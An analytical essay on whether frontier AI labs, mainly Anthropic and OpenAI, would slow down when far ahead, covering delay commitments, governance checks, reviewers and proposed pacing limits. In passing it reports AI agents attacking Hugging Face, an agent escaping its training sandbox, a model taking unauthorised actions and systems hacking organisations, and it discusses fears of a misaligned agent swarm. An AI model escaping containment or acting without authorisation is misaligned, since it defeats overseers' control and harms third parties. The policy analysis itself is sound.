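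*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of complaints about the company. Taken literally, the comment would justify a lead of any size. It is also hard to reconcile with June 2026, when Epoch AI's scores put Anthropic narrowly in second place and the company was still doing safety research. A lag of seven weeks would not leave a developer without the models it needed for such research, though a lag of years might.

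### How the duty to delay begins and ends

Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's research automation threshold, and no competitor is close to having one. This duty ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The appendix doesn't name anyone to make these judgements. Under the policy's general rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make most of them.

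| What Anthropic must judge | Evidence that would help | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Internal test results, forecasts, and trials of whether AI can replace its researchers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Whether there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Rivals' unreleased models, training plans and pace of research | Not specified; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |
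| Whether it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Tests of alignment, security and controls on insiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Whether its lead is still significant | Rivals' current progress, including work they keep secret | Not specified; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |

Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, but ends as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. Uncertainty about rivals therefore makes a delay less likely to start and more likely to end. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply and will have to use its best judgement.

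Karnofsky defends this caution about commitments by arguing that a company knows so little about its competitors' safeguards and unreleased models that a stricter rule could force it into an expensive pause nobody thought was a good idea. That concern is reasonable, but the secrecy that makes a possible runaway lead alarming to outsiders can also keep Anthropic's duty from taking effect.

The duty could also end before the safety work does. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of its rival, needs six months to contain the risk, and considers any lead longer than three months significant. If it stops all progress while the rival continues, after five months its lead will have fallen to three. Anthropic could then resume with a month of safety work unfinished.

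Anthropic's reason for this limit is that a careful company with no lead would only be letting a careless one get ahead. The limit makes sense to someone who fears the lead itself, because by then most of the lead is gone. It is much less reassuring to someone who fears an accident, because companies in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut back on safety when the race is close.

Another commitment in Appendix A applies even if Anthropic isn't ahead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. The commitment wouldn't apply if even one of those competitors couldn't show this. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

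### Whether the duty applied in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its research automation threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain.

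Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's pace test lets it count a doubling it only expects. But Appendix A applies to a company that has a highly capable model or will have one imminently. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic meets this condition.

The condition about competitors almost certainly doesn't hold. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on November 30 that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That fits the public rankings. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice, but the narrow gap also means that Appendix A probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay.

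### The incentive to deny crossing a threshold

A company can most easily favour itself when the evidence is ambiguous. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it could not tell whether they had passed them. Under the previous policy, if the company had decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it could have been required to pause.

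Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is valuable because few insiders admit to such pressure, though he was also using it to argue for the new policy.

Critics can point to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Measurements of this kind can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the public wording placed Anthropic below the threshold, where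 less was required of it.

Anthropic has a good answer to the charge that it hid crossing the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by mid-July, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low at that time. But the public didn't learn how close the decision was. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

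To make an honest answer easier to give, Anthropic replaced the automatic pause for crossing the threshold with requirements for ambitious security research, better records, more alignment testing and public reports. GovAI also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached higher thresholds. The November announcement is some evidence that the change worked, since Anthropic declared a threshold met before it could identify a model that had met it.

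Anthropic was able to make the declaration partly because doing so didn't stop any work. Appendix A still places a heavy burden on a company that is clearly ahead, so Anthropic now has less reason to deny that it has automated its research and more reason to emphasise how close its competitors are.

### The incentive to announce great power

A company that wants to sell shares has the opposite temptation, because investors who believe that AI is about to improve itself will pay more for a company that might get there first. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, nine days after it declared the threshold met, in an offering that valued it at about $1.7 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

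Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues from the order of events that Anthropic's warning about its technology was also an advertisement. Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and only then warned that the technology might be becoming too dangerous to keep building. On this view, the warning showed buyers how powerful the product was.

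Anthropic's filings don't fit this theory very well. The company warned investors that its technology could pose a catastrophic or existential risk to humanity, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that its founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that safety might require slowing the growth of AI capabilities, especially when AI itself was accelerating progress. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which would be unusual if the company were seeking publicity.

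Warnings in a prospectus help protect a company if investors later sue, so they are limited evidence of its good intentions. They are more useful as evidence of facts, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors that it wouldn't face for an optimistic blog post.

OpenAI has a similar incentive to exaggerate its "automated research intern", although it also published how often people had to help its agents. Neither company's figures are worthless just because it benefits from them, but outsiders should give more weight to details the company had a reason to leave out.

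### Whether calls for regulation favour the leader

A leading company may also want rules that hold back everyone else. Large companies can most easily afford audits and lawyers, and limiting how fast the whole industry advances could keep the current leaders ahead. One of Calvin's complaints is about a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He thinks it would override significant parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models.

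Amodei replied with examples of decisions that disadvantaged Anthropic, including supporting California's SB 53, delaying Mythos, applying very strict biological-weapons filters and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that the disadvantages were substantial. Amodei himself pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision.

Anthropic also supports export controls, and its motives for doing so are hard to separate. The controls may keep dangerous capabilities away from an authoritarian government, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and help preserve the US lead over China. Anthropic would take the same position whether it sincerely believed the controls were good for the world or wanted to protect its business.

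The contents of a proposed rule are easier to judge than the motives behind it. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary compliance work. Amodei's November proposal would limit self-improvement and let regulators block the training, internal use and commercial release of new models if the risk was unacceptable. Those rules would also restrict Anthropic, and a limit on self-improvement would first affect the companies closest to achieving it. Judged by its contents, the draft bill is harder to defend if Calvin is right that it would give the government little power.

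### Who has the final word

When Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, they normally inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. This could provide a check on Appendix A. If Anthropic ended a delay because its rivals had caught up, while the overall risk was still high, it would probably be relying on marginal risk and would need their approval. But it wouldn't need it if its executives concluded that the risk was low.

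Anthropic created the Trust to give people without a financial stake in the company influence over its board. In 2023, it said the trustees would eventually choose a majority of directors, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also consult them on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but only the board has to approve those changes.

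OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the main advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff appointed by the company's leaders. The group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI has no rule requiring more caution when it is far ahead. At both companies, the people who decide how much caution a lead requires are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

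### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its general pace and the models it expects. It could stand by that declaration and still avoid the required review by denying that any model in its next report is highly capable. The trustees could still request a review, and Anthropic's separate plan for the threshold calls for at least one outside expert to review its progress.

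Once a review begins, its terms are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information, but they can't order it to stop.

Karnofsky gives two reasons for not requiring such reviews sooner. Reviewers would have great credibility when describing private evidence that Anthropic couldn't easily discuss publicly, and suitable reviewers are hard to find. Anthropic's employees have close ties to AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, so even a reviewer with no shares might hesitate to offend the company. He still thinks the threshold for requiring a review should ideally be lower.

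METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can do with good access and how a company can limit what they do. METR could compare the public Risk Report with the private one, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. A company that simply wanted to protect its lead could justify secrecy in the same way.

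A reviewer who sees only Anthropic's data can't determine how far ahead it is. *Embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could do better. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. McCandlish described this as separate from METR's investigation.

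If the same organisation placed evaluators in both companies, it could compare their best internal models on the same dates. The companies would have to let it do this and report the result to someone, such as the Trust or a government. They might refuse for fear that evaluators would carry secrets between them. The pledges are voluntary, though Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

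### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

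By 2026, someone could argue that the clause in OpenAI's Charter applied to Anthropic. IBTimes UK reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks the company might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027. But self-improvement isn't the same as the general intelligence described in the Charter, and OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether Anthropic was close enough and careful enough. OpenAI isn't known to have acted on the clause and was still competing for first place in 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI would consider itself bound if the conditions were met.

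The promise would also do little about a runaway lead. It applies when OpenAI is behind, and joining the leader would make the race less reckless but put the combined project further ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI was two months behind the leader and the next company was eight months behind, the leader's nearest competitor would go from two months behind to eight. The merger might reduce the risk of an accident but increase the danger of a preventive attack or an illegitimate concentration of power.

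### Three tests of a promise

A company that intended to keep its lead whatever the consequences could make the same reassuring statements as a careful one. A company's promises are more credible if outsiders can check whether it keeps them, if keeping them means giving something up, and if it can't easily get out of them. The table applies these tests to the promises and checks at Anthropic and OpenAI.

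| Promise or check | Can outsiders verify it? | What does it cost the company? | Can the company release itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay when clearly ahead | Hardly, because they can't see rivals' unreleased models | Possibly months of progress, but only if it applies | Yes, by deciding that its lead is no longer significant |
| Approval by Anthropic's board and Trust | Partly, through published Risk Reports | A delay, or a refusal | Yes, if executives decide that marginal risk isn't central |
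| Anthropic's external reviews | Yes for the conclusions, much less for the evidence | Embarrassment and some risk of leaks | Partly, though the Trust can demand a review |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, if the evaluators can publish or report to a regulator | Loss of secrecy and control | Yes, unless a law or contract prevents it |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Hardly, because its advice is internal | Little, unless leaders follow unwelcome advice | Yes, because leaders can reject the advice |
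| OpenAI's Charter promise | Only after OpenAI acts on it | Its independent position in the race | Yes, by deciding that no project qualifies |

The two promises that would be most burdensome to keep, Appendix A and the Charter clause, are also among the easiest for the companies to avoid. Either company could conclude that the conditions didn't apply, without openly breaking its promise, and outsiders would rarely have the information to disagree.

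Companies can also change their rules. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell too far behind, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Karnofsky answers the general charge that Anthropic can revise its promises whenever it likes by noting that this revision took about a year. A year of internal debate makes an impulsive change difficult, but it wouldn't stop a company that had decided well in advance to keep its lead.

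He doesn't believe any leading company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, although he thinks a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat. Appendix A is meant for that rare case, so it may still influence a company that already wants to be careful.

Even the cost of a precaution can be hard to measure. Anthropic's shares were up 8% around the time it announced its six-week training delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cited the Financial Times. Other news may have moved the price, and Anthropic could still lose customers later because of the delay. But if investors reward a company for appearing careful, a short delay is weak evidence that the company would give up a large lead.

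Anthropic could make Appendix A more credible by publishing its definition of a "significant" lead and requiring the Trust's approval before it ends a delay on the grounds that rivals have caught up. The trustees would still need to know about those rivals' unreleased models, and they could get reliable information only if the other companies also allowed outside inspections.

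## What companies did in 2026 when caution could cost them their lead

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed or stopped some of their work in 2026, while they were still close competitors. The companies' reported reasons in the five cases below did not include being too far ahead of their rivals.

| Decision | Reported reason | What the company gave up | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos, February to June | The model could help attackers | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Anyone could see that it wasn't on general sale, but not how staff used it |
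| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | No known outside check |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | Safety and security work | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | No known outside check |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | A planned release | Anyone could see that it wasn't released |
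| Anthropic delays training its next model, November to January | Security of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks | Nobody outside can check the dates, but the company faces legal risk if it misled investors |

### Finished models that stayed off the market

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but limited access to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Despite this restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and that he thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

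Amodei's comment leaves open whether Anthropic's own researchers used Mythos during those four months. If they did, the company gave up sales but kept the research advantage that could give it a runaway lead.

OpenAI made a similar decision on September 28, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so OpenAI risked losing customers.

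Two months later, though, OpenAI published scores for GPT-6.2 and for a better internal model, as the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 instead of releasing it to the public, but it still had stronger models.

### OpenAI's training pauses

A pause in training has more far-reaching effects than a delayed release because it can slow the company's next model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in August. *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28.

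OpenAI went further in September and paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it during training.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies cut back on safety when they are nearly level. OpenAI was nearly level with Anthropic but still paused. However, the model leaves out customers, courts and governments, and a company whose agents had already attacked another business could have lost more by continuing than by pausing. These pauses show that companies in a close race can be cautious after an accident, but they are weak evidence of whether companies would be cautious before one.

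Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace over the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the changes but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

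### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the move and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

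In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft, Tech Trenches reports. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which is a risk of falling behind rather than of gaining a runaway lead.

Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can tell when training really starts. But Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

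Amodei called six weeks very substantial. It would be half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and between 12% and 23% of the usual American lead over Chinese models, which he put at no more than six to 12 months.

The effect on capabilities could be much smaller. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale internal research continued during the delay. A training run that starts in January can use any better methods researchers find in the meantime, so the model may be late but more capable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

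Reassigning staff may have been a larger sacrifice. Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Those people can no longer work on making the next model more capable, although AI could take over some of their old work.

### A waiting period before models do research

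Anthropic is also testing a rule that directly targets the feedback loop behind a runaway lead. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Security and safety research can continue. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period. He wants to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one.

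Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are broadly similar. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

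A waiting period's effect on a lead depends on who has to wait. If a leader and a follower both wait 60 days, they stay the same distance apart in time. But Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and a law written the same way would let a follower immediately use a model that only matched the leader's.

Suppose the leader finishes a model on day 0 and the follower finishes an equally good one on day 49. Under such a 60-day rule, the follower could start using its model for research on day 49, 11 days before the leader. With a 14-day wait, the leader would still start 35 days before the follower.

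A waiting period is also hard to police, because the same engineer might use a model to fix a security flaw in the morning and speed up a training method in the afternoon. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and that Amodei's essay doesn't call for anyone to verify the 14 days or publish a log.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

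AI company employees asked for a way to slow AI development before Amodei did. In July, 1,134 of them, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Their request concerned how fast the field moves rather than who is ahead.

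In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable than OpenAI's but equally misaligned could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The waiting periods modelled by Gould and Bostock would provide much less time.

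The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting embedded evaluators. Limits on the pace of AI development depended on other companies, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss them. Without an exemption, an agreement between rivals to slow down could look like a cartel.

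Amodei presented a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An equal slowdown would shrink every lead in capability, but a plan promoted as preserving the American lead would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about American dominance.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), comes closer to treating a company's own lead as a problem. It describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company's responsible practices spread to its competitors. Amodei admits that this strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This matches the runaway-lead argument's point about racing, but not its points about preventive attack or illegitimate power.

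Amodei's answer to the tension is to keep competing while sometimes giving up part of the lead for safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this encourages competitors to race towards both superintelligence and better safety practices. Amodei says in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

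The essay also proposes laws requiring companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, even if they never sell it. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In a June essay, he had listed the balance of power between state and society among five policy areas that AI would force governments to rethink. That is closer to the concern about concentrated power, but he didn't give Anthropic's own power as a reason for the six-week delay.

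### Altman and Brockman on a sole winner

OpenAI's leaders wrote more explicitly about the prospect of one company winning. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman reject "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". They want many companies to succeed and write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

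But they don't propose that a company should slow down because it is winning, and their limits would apply whichever company reached them.

They also accept competition between countries and describe the most capable systems as vital to national security. A government that believed this would have reason to fear a foreign lead, even if several companies in the leading country shared that lead.

Altman and Brockman use the September pause to argue for common standards. OpenAI didn't know if other companies were applying similar standards when it had to decide whether to stop. But Constantin points out that their proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

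### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

The proposed limits need a measure that works for every company's models, including unreleased ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one on November 22 in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

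log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the correct token at one position a probability of 1/2 and the correct token at the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

The scores in the table come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

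| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model began solving open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | OpenAI expects further new abilities but doesn't know which |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore accompanied large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score they won't exceed until people can understand and monitor AI better, for example with a successor to the tools that now monitor models' step-by-step reasoning. He expects that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027 and outpace progress in monitoring. He bases his case for limits on this risk, which could arise even if no company had a lead.

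OpenAI's scores improved sharply in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or the two claims may be about different things, since METR's estimate covered finished models' performance on well-specified tasks.

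Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI is the first developer to publish such figures, and outsiders would need comparable ones from every developer to measure a capability lead that includes unreleased models.

Pachocki acknowledges that the scores don't capture improvements made after pretraining and are hard to compare, because developers train and test on different data. Mint's *Explained* also quotes the caveats that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. As models approach that limit, progress will appear to slow even though each small gain may mean a larger increase in ability.

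Comparing developers' models is difficult even on identical text, because the way a model divides words into tokens changes its perplexity. If one model splits a phrase into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, and another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, both give the whole phrase a probability of 1/16. But the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second has a perplexity of 4. Measuring uncertainty per character would fix this, but the models would still differ in their training data.

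The omission of later training is a more serious problem for measuring a lead. Mowshowitz points out that, by OpenAI's scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although almost three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the switch to reasoning models. A company could pull far ahead this way while its models' perplexity barely changed, and a limit based on perplexity alone wouldn't stop it. Partly for this reason, Pachocki proposes using other measurements as well, but he hasn't named a first limit.

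### Why the companies slowed down

Accidents and security failures best explain OpenAI's decisions. It paused some training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and stopped more training after another agent escaped in September. It then halted a model that had taken unauthorised actions. A company responding to failures would act in this order whether it was ahead of its competitors or behind them.

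The same explanation fits Anthropic less well, because the company says no incident caused its six-week delay. But it had disclosed in July that its systems had hacked three organisations, and it has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These are good reasons to improve security before training a more valuable model, even without a new incident.

The evidence for voluntary restraint includes the staff transfers and the decision to delay full internal deployment of a frontier model. Anthropic also disclosed the training delay in a legal document a month before it publicly cited the delay to argue for regulation. But it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, and only later paused the general release of new frontier models, while continuing to sell its existing ones.

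Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, so some funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

A company that pauses its training doesn't hold anyone else back, and its competitors may use the time. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan source Freedom Bunker. The suspicion that leading companies want to restrain their rivals therefore applies to the laws and limits they propose, not to their pauses.

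The suspicion predates these proposals. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed and judged the company's concern sincere. Sincere people can still propose rules that help their employer, so the rules themselves are better evidence of whether they favour the company.

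The record is mixed. Amodei's November proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most start-ups but burden a company trying to catch up. The draft bill that Calvin criticised would have let the federal government ask a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The November proposal would restrict Anthropic more than that bill, because regulators could act on any unacceptable risk and states could go further in most areas.

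It would also give the regulator a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A president who controlled the agency could use it against companies that refused to cooperate. Judicial review and a public process would reduce that danger, and Amodei does want a well-defined procedure for such decisions.

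The closest Anthropic has come to treating its own advantage as a reason for restraint was in 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training the first Claude that summer but decided not to release it, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. A company can evidently give up a lead because it fears starting a race, but Anthropic had only about 50 employees and no public shareholders at the time, and a competitor only months behind undid most of the benefit.
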